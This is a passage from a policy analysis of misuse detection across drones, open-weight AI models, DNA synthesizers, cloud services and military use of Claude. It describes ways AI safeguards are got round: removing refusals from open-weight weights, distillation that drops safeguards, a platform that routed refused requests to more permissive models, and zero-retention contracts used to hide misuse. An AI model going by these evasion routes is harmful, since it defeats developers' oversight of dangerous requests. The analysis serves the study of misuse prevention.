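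This is a reason for concern about the new system, which turned every restricted zone into an enhanced warning zone. But the Tampa study can't show how many flights the lock prevented. Perhaps hardly anyone wanted to fly in the restricted zones, and a pilot who ignores a warning about a neighbourhood a few miles from an airport might still obey one beside a runway. The researchers also counted each of the 129 detections as a separate pilot choosing to ignore a warning, though they detected only 77 drones. AeroScope could record one flight several times if a building briefly blocked the signal.

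**Impatient pilots** included many people with permission to fly, and the lock delayed their legal flights while they waited for DJI. Impatient pilots without permission could get past the lock more easily in authorization zones, where DJI required little more than a phone number and a credit card for verification. That would deter someone who didn't want to leave a name, but it didn't establish that the flight was legal. The pilots in the two Tampa detections in authorization zones may or may not have had permission.

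Determined pilots could modify a DJI drone or use another company's. In 2023 and 2024, while DJI's lock was still in force in the United States, Wallace, Rice and colleagues recorded drone flights around several cities. One drone took off from a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and flew over a federal prison and then the county jail. Prisons were among the places DJI blocked. The researchers called the flight suspect but did not establish that it was illegal. The drone may have been another make, or its pilot may have had permission.

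There is no public estimate of how many people removed the lock from their drones. DJI would have had trouble making one, because those owners had good reason to avoid contacting the company.

### Incident figures before and after

If the lock prevented many dangerous flights, incidents should have increased after DJI removed it. The available figures point in different directions.

In the United States, the FAA collects reports of drone sightings from pilots, the police and the public. It received 304 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 382 in the same quarter of 2019, according to *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026). The title refers to a rise from 320 reports in the first quarter of 2026 to 601 in the second, but this seems to be seasonal, since there were 617 in the second quarter of 2025.

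Reported incursions by unidentified drones at British airports rose from 43 in 2023, the last year of mandatory blocking in the UK, to 70 in 2024, according to government figures obtained by PoliticsHome (2025). Another 83 were reported in 2025 up to 9 October. DroneXL (2026) reports that drones disrupted eight British air ambulance flights in 2023, six in 2024 and nine in 2025. Antennas in several European cities recorded more than twice as many close encounters between drones and crewed aircraft in 2024 as in 2023, according to Unmanned Airspace.

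| Measure | With mandatory blocking | After DJI began removing it |
|---|---|---|
| US sighting reports, October to December | 382 (2019) | 304 (2025) |
| UK airport incursions | 43 (2023) | 70 (2024); 83 (to 9 October 2025) |
| UK air ambulance flights disrupted | 8 (2023) | 6 (2024); 9 (2025) |
| Close encounters detected in European cities | 1,743 (2023) | More than double (2024) |

When DJI defended the American change in January 2025, it said there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe. That now looks too confident, given the British airport figures. The rise from 43 to 70 is larger than chance would usually produce if the incidents were independent. The air ambulance figures are too small for their changes to mean much.

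But removing the lock may not have caused the rise. Airports in several European countries were reporting mysterious drones during this period, and the House of Commons Defence Committee raised the possibility of sabotage. The lock was least likely to stop saboteurs. The European antennas were also moved between ten sites and did not record for the same number of days at each, so the number of recorded encounters could have doubled without any change in how people flew.

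The American figures are no better as evidence that the change was harmless. Many sightings are mistakes. In June 2026 an airline crew reported a possible drone near Newark airport, but an investigation involving the FBI found no evidence of one. Three days later a pilot approaching John F. Kennedy airport reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, but an inspection found no damage. Public attention also affects how many sightings people report. The Debrief describes a "sharp escalation" in dangerous incursions in early 2025, but this came just after widespread excitement about supposed mystery drones over New Jersey.

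None of the totals separates DJI drones from others or shows whether a drone was somewhere the old lock would have kept it from flying. Drones also lost the lock on different days, because owners had to install the new map. The FAA began fully enforcing its Remote ID rule in March 2024, so any effect of that rule would be mixed with the effect of removing the lock.

Researchers might be able to run a better test in Europe, where DJI removed the lock in some countries a year earlier than in others. They could compare incidents in the two groups, counting only those in places that DJI used to block. Wallace, Rice and colleagues predict that incursions will increase in the United States, but they finished collecting data before DJI removed the lock there and acknowledge that the effect is unknown.

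### Remote ID

DJI says Remote ID, the radio signal a drone uses to identify itself, has made much of the old geofencing system unnecessary. The FAA compares Remote ID to a licence plate. A drone with Remote ID built in broadcasts an identification number, its position, height and speed, and the pilot's position. Owners of older drones can attach a separate transmitter, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position.

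A drone broadcasts its Remote ID signal to nearby receivers by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. In 2019 the FAA proposed that drones also send the information over the internet to a service provider, which would have let people follow flights from anywhere. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2021 because of practical difficulties. As a result, neither the maker nor the FAA receives the signal unless it has a receiver in range, which leaves detection to the police and the owners of sensitive sites.

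Tracing a drone's signal can work very well. In December 2024, Boston police used a drone's signal to find and arrest two men who had been flying it near Logan airport, according to SAN's *Drones linked to most near midair collisions at 30 US airports*. The police didn't have to know who owned the drone, because the signal could lead them to the pilot.

But many drones don't broadcast. Wallace, Rice and colleagues report that by April 2025 only half of the drones on the FAA's commercial register had Remote ID, and only 31% of those on its recreational register did. Some of the others may be old drones that nobody flies any more. Rupprecht Law found that 62% of registered aircraft from DJI and three other companies appeared not to comply, but the other three mainly make agricultural drones, so this is poor evidence about hobbyists. The rule also exempts recreational drones that weigh 250 grams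 or less. These are popular with beginners, who were among the people the lock had helped most.

Remote ID signals are also useful only where someone can receive them. Receivers have a range of about ten miles at best, and there is no national network of them. GAO's *Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the local police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. To get an owner's name, they had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who typically replied within 48 hours, while most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies interviewed about this said they needed the information immediately. The FAA and the Department of Homeland Security were working on giving police direct access but had no timetable.

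Slow identification is less of a problem when the aim is to punish a pilot afterwards. The FAA has announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 flights, including $14,790 for one near the stadium during the 2023 Super Bowl. The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports* reports that some safety experts want every manufacturer to be required to include geofencing. They also want a system like speed cameras that would read a drone's signal and mail its owner a ticket.

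An automatic ticket would require a way to tell which flights were legal. In July 2024 the FAA closed part of the airspace over Indianapolis for a few hours for a VIP visit. Wallace, Rice and colleagues had receivers in the city and detected two drones flying in the closed area. Both were DJI models, even though DJI's lock was still in force. One hovered with a clear view of the protected site, and the researchers suspected that it belonged to the police. The other had a poor view and worried them slightly more. The signals gave the position of each drone and its pilot to within a few streets, but the researchers could not confirm what either was doing.

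## Uses that the maker cannot observe

Some makers receive almost no information about how customers use their products. The product may work without any connection to its maker, as an offline 3D printer does. The maker may have promised not to monitor its customers, or secrecy rules may forbid a customer, such as an army, from telling the maker anything. A maker can often get some of this information, but only if someone gives up some privacy or control.

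### Open-weight AI models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer does not receive the prompts they enter, and it may not know who has a copy.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models. American and European companies publish weights too. Keeping a model closed may therefore only delay people from getting similar abilities without anyone watching.

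A consultant used Claude to engineer the surveillance system in Mali. The developer of the model that the finished system uses probably does not know about this use unless someone has told it.

The developer of an open-weight model has most of its influence before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or decide not to publish the weights. Afterwards it can forbid misuse in the licence, but it can't see who breaks the licence or recall the copies.

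A refusal built into an open-weight model is also weaker than a lock on a drone. DJI supplied the software that enforced its no-fly zones, whereas people who download a model choose their own software to run it. They can alter the weights as well, and people have published versions of many models that no longer refuse. Users can also avoid logging, because the weights can't record anything and any log would have to be in the software, which users can replace.

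Hosting companies could observe some of the uses that the maker cannot. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users pay a company to run the model for them. That company receives the prompts and could check them much as Anthropic does. But some of its customers will have chosen an open-weight model for privacy, and people can run smaller models on an ordinary laptop without a hosting company.

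Distillation could also move abilities from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over when another company trains a model on Claude's answers. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or computer security even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but its point about safeguards is hard to dispute. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign, publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models.

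### Benchtop DNA synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer builds DNA in its owner's laboratory from a sequence the owner enters, so no DNA company receives an order. Berman (2026) warns in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that this will make it much harder to monitor who is using the technology and why.

People had anticipated this problem by 2004, when, according to Epstein and colleagues, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that the government license both DNA synthesizers and the chemicals they use. A 2007 report on the governance of synthetic DNA named the owners of benchtop synthesizers as one of three groups that policy could target, along with DNA companies and the people who use their products.

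The manufacturer of a synthesizer knows its first buyer and can ask the same questions a DNA company asks, but it has to ask them before it knows what the buyer will make. The answers may be out of date once the machine has a new owner or a new student starts using it. Licensing each user would be a stricter check. Berman concludes that licensing buyers of synthetic DNA would severely restrict the market.

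The manufacturer can also build in screening. Berman reports that people have discussed putting it in the machines or in cloud services connected to them. A machine that screens by itself can work offline and keeps the laboratory's sequences private. But its list of dangerous sequences will become out of date unless somebody updates it, and every machine would hold a copy that someone could steal. As with a drone that does not take off, the manufacturer might never learn that the machine had blocked a job.

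Cloud screening solves several of these problems. The manufacturer can update and protect the list in one place, and it can ask an expert to review a doubtful sequence. But the laboratory needs a connection for every job and has to trust the service with its designs. A system like SecureDNA, which compares sequences without reading them, could reduce the need for that trust.

Berman describes a more modest proposal by Church and the protein designer David Baker to store all synthetic gene sequences in secure archives that people would open only in an emergency. After a suspicious outbreak, investigators could search for whoever had made a matching sequence. This would help with attribution and might deter someone who expected such a search. It would do little for detection, because nobody would search the archives until the harm had begun.

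| What the maker can do | Open-weight model | Benchtop synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the buyer | No, if anyone can download the weights | Yes, at the first sale |
| Build in a check | Yes, but users can remove it | Yes, on the machine or through a cloud service |
| Keep a log | Only if whoever runs the model cooperates | Yes, on the machine or in an outside archive |
| Act on a public report of misuse | It can change future models but not recall copies | It may be able to refuse supplies, repairs or cloud access |

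In the last row, the synthesizer's manufacturer has an advantage because the owner has to keep buying chemicals. If the manufacturer sells them, it can at least stop supplying a customer after a warning.

### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention contract, an AI company can check each request as it arrives but doesn't keep the exchange. If a request later turns out to have been part of an attack, investigators have no earlier conversations to read.

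Many businesses have good reasons to keep a maker from observing how they use its product. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes what the company heard from more than 100 of them. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold nonpublic information, and drug companies hold safety reports. Strict rules govern who may see these records. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts with them.

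Zero-retention contracts can also hide misuse. After blocking the chikungunya grant application, Anthropic discovered a platform that used a zero-retention service to conceal what its customers, including virologists, were asking Claude. The platform's developers did their own work outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, which probably made them easier to investigate. After the ban in May 2026, the scientists kept using Claude through other companies with zero-retention arrangements.

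Anthropic says that research groups linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls, including by abusing zero-retention contracts. It doesn't say how many customers with these contracts were involved, or how many were honest. This is good evidence that zero retention can hide misuse, but not that it often does.

Zero retention can also harm honest customers who have it, because if someone steals their key, the maker keeps no record of the thief's requests either.

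Anthropic's first remedy was a June 2026 rule that it would keep exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. To limit the intrusion, it says it prevents all its staff from reading the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention while it introduces a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. It planned to make the replacement broadly available in autumn 2026.

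With the new system, a customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of a stolen key. It sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

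This should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to stop the criminal and knows what its employees normally do. It could fail badly if the customer is misusing the model. For example, an alert about the virologists' platform would help little if it went to the people running it. Anthropic says that the system doesn't require its own staff to review anything, but it hasn't explained in detail what happens when a customer ignores an alert. The choice of eligible customers therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on the same imperfect checks as any other vetting.

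### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A cloud company can also promise not to look at material that it stores. Microsoft's Azure service rents out storage and computing power, and Microsoft promises to respect the privacy of what customers keep there. In 2025 this promise conflicted with Microsoft's rule that customers may not use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

In February 2025, an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) first raised the issue, reporting that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had risen sharply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to establish more facts. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's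 terms.

Microsoft explained in the same statement why this finding was weak. It cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and it could not see the ministry's work on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (+972 Magazine, *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*). The journalists interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the *Guardian* obtained leaked Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the journalists could not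 tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

Three intelligence sources said that the unit's archive had helped the army plan deadly air strikes in Gaza. Several others said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft began a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Again, nobody opened the customer's files. Smith (2025), Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used only the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He reported that these records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

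On 25 September Microsoft disabled some subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, cutting off its access to particular storage and AI services. It did not name the unit, and it continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith thanked the *Guardian*, whose sources had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft's action may have come too late to affect the recordings. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reported that the archive contained as much as 8,000 terabytes, and that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. The Israeli military also had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not say how it would prevent the surveillance from moving to one of them, and that an Israeli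 security official claimed the decision had caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the armed forces.

### What Microsoft could have known

Smith's explanation suggests that the privacy promise kept Microsoft from finding out, which is only partly convincing because the second review kept the promise and still found evidence. Investigators had also searched company documents for the first review and found no violation. The biggest difference may have been that the *Guardian* told Microsoft where to look, although the second review also had more outside help. Like SpaceX in Myanmar, Microsoft seems to have had useful data before it had a reason to examine it.

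Some employees may have known more than the company's records showed. Sources told the journalists that Microsoft engineers worked closely with Unit 8200 to build a separate area within Azure. One said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denies knowing of any surveillance of civilians. It told the *Guardian* that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*.

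Daily Sabah later reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary would leave, and that the inquiry had considered whether employees in Israel fully informed the company's leadership. If they did not, part of Microsoft's problem was poor internal communication, which it could fix without reading any customer's files.

The Microsoft inquiry ended on 4 June 2026, according to Davies and Abraham (2026) in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises better checks before national security contracts and further reviews when circumstances change. Employees can now report concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wish. The company will also review how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. This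 could matter because an employee with such a clearance may learn something about a customer and be legally unable to tell head office.

The Decoder criticised the inquiry because nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. Opening the files would have settled more of the facts, but it would also have broken a privacy promise that hospitals, banks and other governments rely on. Microsoft could in future promise privacy except where there is credible evidence of serious abuse. Customers would then have to trust Microsoft to judge what was credible, which an intelligence agency would be unlikely to accept.

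### Claude and the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026 a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* reports at least 150 deaths in total, though the United Nations had not confirmed a figure.

The US military was using Claude during the war. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of an AI platform that runs Claude. This does not establish that Claude had anything to do with the school.

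Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, Manson and Chang (2026) report in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*. Amodei began, "We don't have access to," then said that the company did not know. Manson and Chang describe this as part of a wider gap in what AI executives know about military uses of their products.

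Amodei nevertheless said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. According to Amnesty International USA, the reason was that "a human made that final call, not Claude". Even if that is correct, Claude could have suggested the target, summarised a document or played no part at all. Anthropic also has to rely on the military for the claim that a human decided, since it couldn't observe the decision.

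The strike may not have been misuse. Channel 4 News cites a *New York Times* report in which officials said that outdated targeting data may have led to a mistaken strike. If so, it was an accident, because the people involved meant to hit a different kind of target. Even complete records of Claude's use might have contained no sign of bad intent. Claude's developer could still have learned from them whether the model had repeated the outdated data or failed to question it, and would need to know this to make the model safer.

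The military could let a few Anthropic employees with security clearances inspect its classified records of how it uses the company's models. These employees could check whether the military had followed Anthropic's terms, but they might not be allowed to tell their colleagues, so Anthropic as a whole would learn little. The military would also be sharing its secrets with more people. Alternatively, a government inspector could examine the records and tell Anthropic only whether a violation had occurred. Anthropic would then have to trust an official who works for the same government as the military.

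Legislators can press the military to publish what it knows. By June the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill that would limit Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he released the inquiry into the strike, according to Amnesty International USA. In late November *Newsweek* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

### Are outsiders the real detectors?

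Journalists exposed Unit 8200's use of Azure and reported the possible cause of the Minab strike. Outsiders also found Starlink terminals in Myanmar's scam compounds and on Russian drones before SpaceX acted publicly. These cases alone do not show that makers only respond to misuse that outsiders have detected.

The claim that makers can't detect misuse is much more plausible for those that can't observe their customers than for those that can. Anthropic found most of the influence operations in its September report without an outside tip. It also found biological research that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering, because the scientists had described it to Claude in private. The company argues that AI developers now have information about threats that even governments lack.

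Many outsiders who detect misuse also depend on insiders. The *Guardian* and its partners needed sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and the *New York Times* needed officials willing to talk. This kind of detection works best when many people know about a project and at least one objects. Someone working alone with a downloaded model or a benchtop synthesizer may have no colleague who could tell a reporter.

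Victims know that they have been harmed but usually not which products were involved. The families in Minab knew at once that a missile had hit the school, but they could not find out whether an AI model had been used. Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded could hardly have known that the recordings were stored on a server in the Netherlands.

Makers can reply that they don't have to notice misuse first if they act on what outsiders find. Microsoft disabled the ministry's subscriptions 50 days after the *Guardian*'s article. Lawfare describes this as a sign that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit government surveillance, a power that brings new responsibilities. When the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner sent their tip about the radio operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic could compare it with the account's conversations, ban the account and build automated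 checks for similar operations. The journalists and investigators could not have done any of that.

To act on a report, a maker needs a way to confirm it and some control over the product. Microsoft had both because it could check its business records and disable a subscription. The developer of an open-weight model might be able to confirm a report from published evidence, but it couldn't withdraw the model from the person misusing it. Anthropic could decline to renew a military contract, but as of June it could not establish whether Claude had been involved in the strike people were asking about.

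## Whether misuse moves to suppliers that do not check

*Displacement* is the movement of misuse from suppliers that check to suppliers that do not. If everyone a maker blocks goes on to do the same harm with someone else's product, the maker's checks inconvenience honest customers and protect nobody. For checks to be pointless in this way, four things have to be true:

1. The blocked user keeps trying instead of giving up.
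2. Another supplier will serve them.
3. That supplier's product is about as good.
4. Switching costs little in money, time or risk.

Even then, the argument would count against prevention more than detection, because a maker that has identified a dangerous customer can still warn other companies or the police after the customer leaves.

Displacement is hard to measure because makers rarely see where a blocked customer goes. Orders stop whether the customer gives up or finds another supplier.

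### Three cases involving Claude

In three of its 2026 cases, Anthropic could see at least part of what blocked users did next.

The chikungunya grant application came through a platform that gave virologists and other life scientists covert access to AI models. The platform's developer knew these customers disliked being blocked, and built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May, the developer switched biology requests to more permissive models.

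This is good evidence that some blocked users persist and that another supplier will serve them. Switching also took the scientists almost no effort, because the platform did it for them. The competitors' models were probably not a full replacement, since the operator made the effort to regain access to Claude within days, and Claude later helped edit the virus research. Anthropic doesn't report how good the other models' answers were.

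Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, wanted to copy the computer-security abilities of leading US models by distillation. It first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to another US company's leading model and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

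This is the clearest example of displacement because the reason for the move is known. It supports all four premises to some extent, since Zhipu persisted, found an alternative quickly and could use another company's best model. But part of the misuse moved to one of Anthropic's own products. Anthropic could reduce that part on its own by putting stronger safeguards on its older models, but this would also block more honest users.

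Anthropic's classifiers block the avian-influenza researcher's work on its stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest. These gave mainly clerical help, which Anthropic estimates was substantially less than a more capable model would have given. This case weakens the premise that a blocked user's alternative is as good as the blocked product. However, the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company could not see whether the researcher was also using other companies' models.

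A fourth user already had an alternative to Claude. This defence researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could not have cut off that model. The researcher still used Claude, presumably because it was better at some of the work.

These cases probably overstate how persistent blocked users are, because someone who gave up after one refusal would be unlikely to appear in a threat report. They also reflect only the situation in 2026. As open-weight models catch up, a check on a closed model may only delay a determined user, but the delay is still useful if others use it to fix software flaws or improve vaccines.

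### How much of the DNA market screens

Estimates of how much synthetic DNA is screened differ widely, partly because they count different things. The industry consortium's 80% figure is its members' share of the world's DNA synthesis. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) cautions that nobody knows what percentage of DNA is actually screened. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) reports that experts think 20% of orders go unscreened, but that number may just be the consortium's 80% subtracted from 100%.

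Screening looks much rarer by number of companies. IBBIS has mapped more than 700 known providers, and only 69 of them, just under 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. This figure and the earlier one could both be right, because a few very large companies make much of the world's synthetic DNA. The 69 is also a minimum, since a company may screen without advertising it. Namdeo and Ameneiros (2026) point out in *India's DNA synthesis landscape* that the total of more than 700 includes companies that resell or distribute DNA.

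Buyers have fewer alternatives for longer pieces of DNA, which are harder to make. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that supply gene-length DNA and argues that people can't easily make it at home.

Someone looking for a supplier that does not screen needs only one, however small, so the share of companies that screen matters more here than the share of orders that are screened. Companies that screen may also do it badly. In the MIT exercise, 12 of the 13 consortium members that were tested shipped the material, although the consortium disputed what this showed.

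Zakaria and colleagues argue that uneven rules encourage buyers to place high-risk orders with less regulated suppliers. These suppliers may also be cheaper and faster because they don't run checks. Such a shift is plausible, but it is a prediction. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so there is no record of which suppliers such a person would choose.

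Honest customers sometimes move to suppliers that do check. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants.

### Deterrence when buyers don't know who checks

In the essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Sentinel Bio staff argue that one careless supplier doesn't make everyone else's screening useless. They want more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030, without buyers knowing which suppliers do. A criminal would then risk an investigation with every order, and might decide not to try.

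Suppose 80% of suppliers check, and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. (In NIST's monthly tests, the typical company does better than 90% on known sequences.) If a buyer picks a supplier at random, the chance that it catches the order is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the buyer places three independent orders, the chance that all three get through is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28, or about 2%, so the chance that suppliers catch at least one is about 98%.

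The result is much worse if some of the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance of catching one order | Chance of catching at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of suppliers check, and the buyer chooses at random | 72% | 98% |
| The same, but a sequence that one check misses gets past every check | 72% | 89% |
| The same as the first row, but half of buyers know a supplier that doesn't check | 36% | 49% |
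| Every buyer knows a supplier that doesn't check | 0% | 0% |
| Only 69 of 700 suppliers check, and the buyer chooses at random | 9% | 24% |

How much misuse screening catches depends most on whether buyers know of a supplier that doesn't check. If they all do, even excellent screening by the other suppliers catches nothing.

For the 98% figure to be reassuring, the first catch must also lead to an investigation that stops the buyer. If suppliers only refuse suspicious orders rather than reporting them, the buyer can keep trying. Under the original assumptions, someone who tries up to three suppliers has a 63% chance of getting the DNA from one of them.

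IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, and IFP reports that theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it. But car thieves usually steal many cars. If 2% of cars have a transmitter, someone who steals 100 at random has an 87% chance of taking at least one car with a transmitter. A person who needs only a few DNA orders runs much less risk at the same coverage, so screening has to be far more common than LoJack was.

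IFP's own model supports a similar conclusion. The model, developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, follows an imaginary attacker who may be deterred, may find a supplier that doesn't screen, or may fail and try again. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% has almost no benefit, but the benefits grow quickly above 50 or 60%. IFP calls 80% a target and doesn't claim that anything special happens at that level. The essay explains the model's steps but doesn't give the probabilities behind them, so the general shape of the result is more useful than any exact threshold.

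IFP opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because they would show criminals which suppliers to avoid. The list that HHS will publish under the new US policy has this drawback, although criminals won't know for certain whether a supplier missing from it screens.

### Drones and 3D printers

Some of DJI's rivals never used geofencing, so drone pilots always had alternatives. But a pilot who already owned a DJI drone would have had to buy a second drone from another maker, and a careless pilot who didn't know about the restrictions had no reason to. Displacement was therefore mainly a problem with determined pilots. DJI has since withdrawn its mandatory blocking, so pilots no longer need to switch makers to avoid it.

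The New York and California laws restrict sales of 3D printers, so they won't add blocking to printers that people already own, and owners can keep using these at no cost. People can also build printers from parts, but this takes a beginner time and some skill, so casual users are less likely to switch.

### A common legal duty

The most direct remedy is to require every supplier to check for misuse, which would leave misusers with fewer alternatives. Hovde and colleagues argue that a uniform requirement would also reduce costs, because DNA companies told them that the greatest expense came from not knowing how much screening was enough.

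A screening requirement in one country can affect suppliers elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30 to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases. Foreign companies would want access to the American market, so requiring every supplier that sells there to screen could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

The United States, China and the European Union together have about 69% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, according to IFP's figures. Even if all three required screening and every company complied, reaching IFP's 80% target would depend on other countries or on voluntary screening. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding global standard exists, so the scrutiny an order receives can depend more on where the customer places it than on how dangerous it is.

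A legal duty could cover companies that run AI models for customers, but it could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### Sharing warnings

Makers can also warn each other about customers they have blocked. In *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (2026), Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues at the nonprofit MITRE Corporation call it "venue shopping" when a customer tries other DNA suppliers after one has refused or questioned an order. A supplier that screens orders by itself can't detect this. The researchers propose a network in which suppliers share information about orders and customers and receive legal protection for doing so. The network could also measure how often venue shopping occurs, which nobody currently knows.

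Their precedent is a US aviation network through which companies share data about safety hazards, but companies in a DNA network would be sharing suspicions about customers. If one company wrongly flagged a scientist, every other company might become suspicious too. Seltzer and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, and acknowledge that suppliers would worry about liability, competition law and losing business. Cooperation between countries may be harder still. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent companies from sharing information about suspicious customers.

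In March 2025, all the AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists potential threat actors as an example of this information. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center to bring such information together.

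Sharing is particularly useful when misusers divide their activity between suppliers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to avoid detection by any single supplier.

Most of the evidence that sharing works comes from individual successes. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the political posts in Kenya, and one from WhatsApp led OpenAI to the scammers in Poipet. But Anthropic shared its findings about the virology platform with the affected AI companies and with governments, and the operator was back within days.

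Nobody seems to have measured whether sharing information reduces total misuse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun exchanging information about distillation. Between May and July, Anthropic recorded a distillation campaign by Alibaba, the largest it had seen. The exchange didn't deter Alibaba, but it may have helped Anthropic recognise the campaign. The companies could make the effect of the exchange easier to judge by publishing how many accounts they ban because of each other's warnings.
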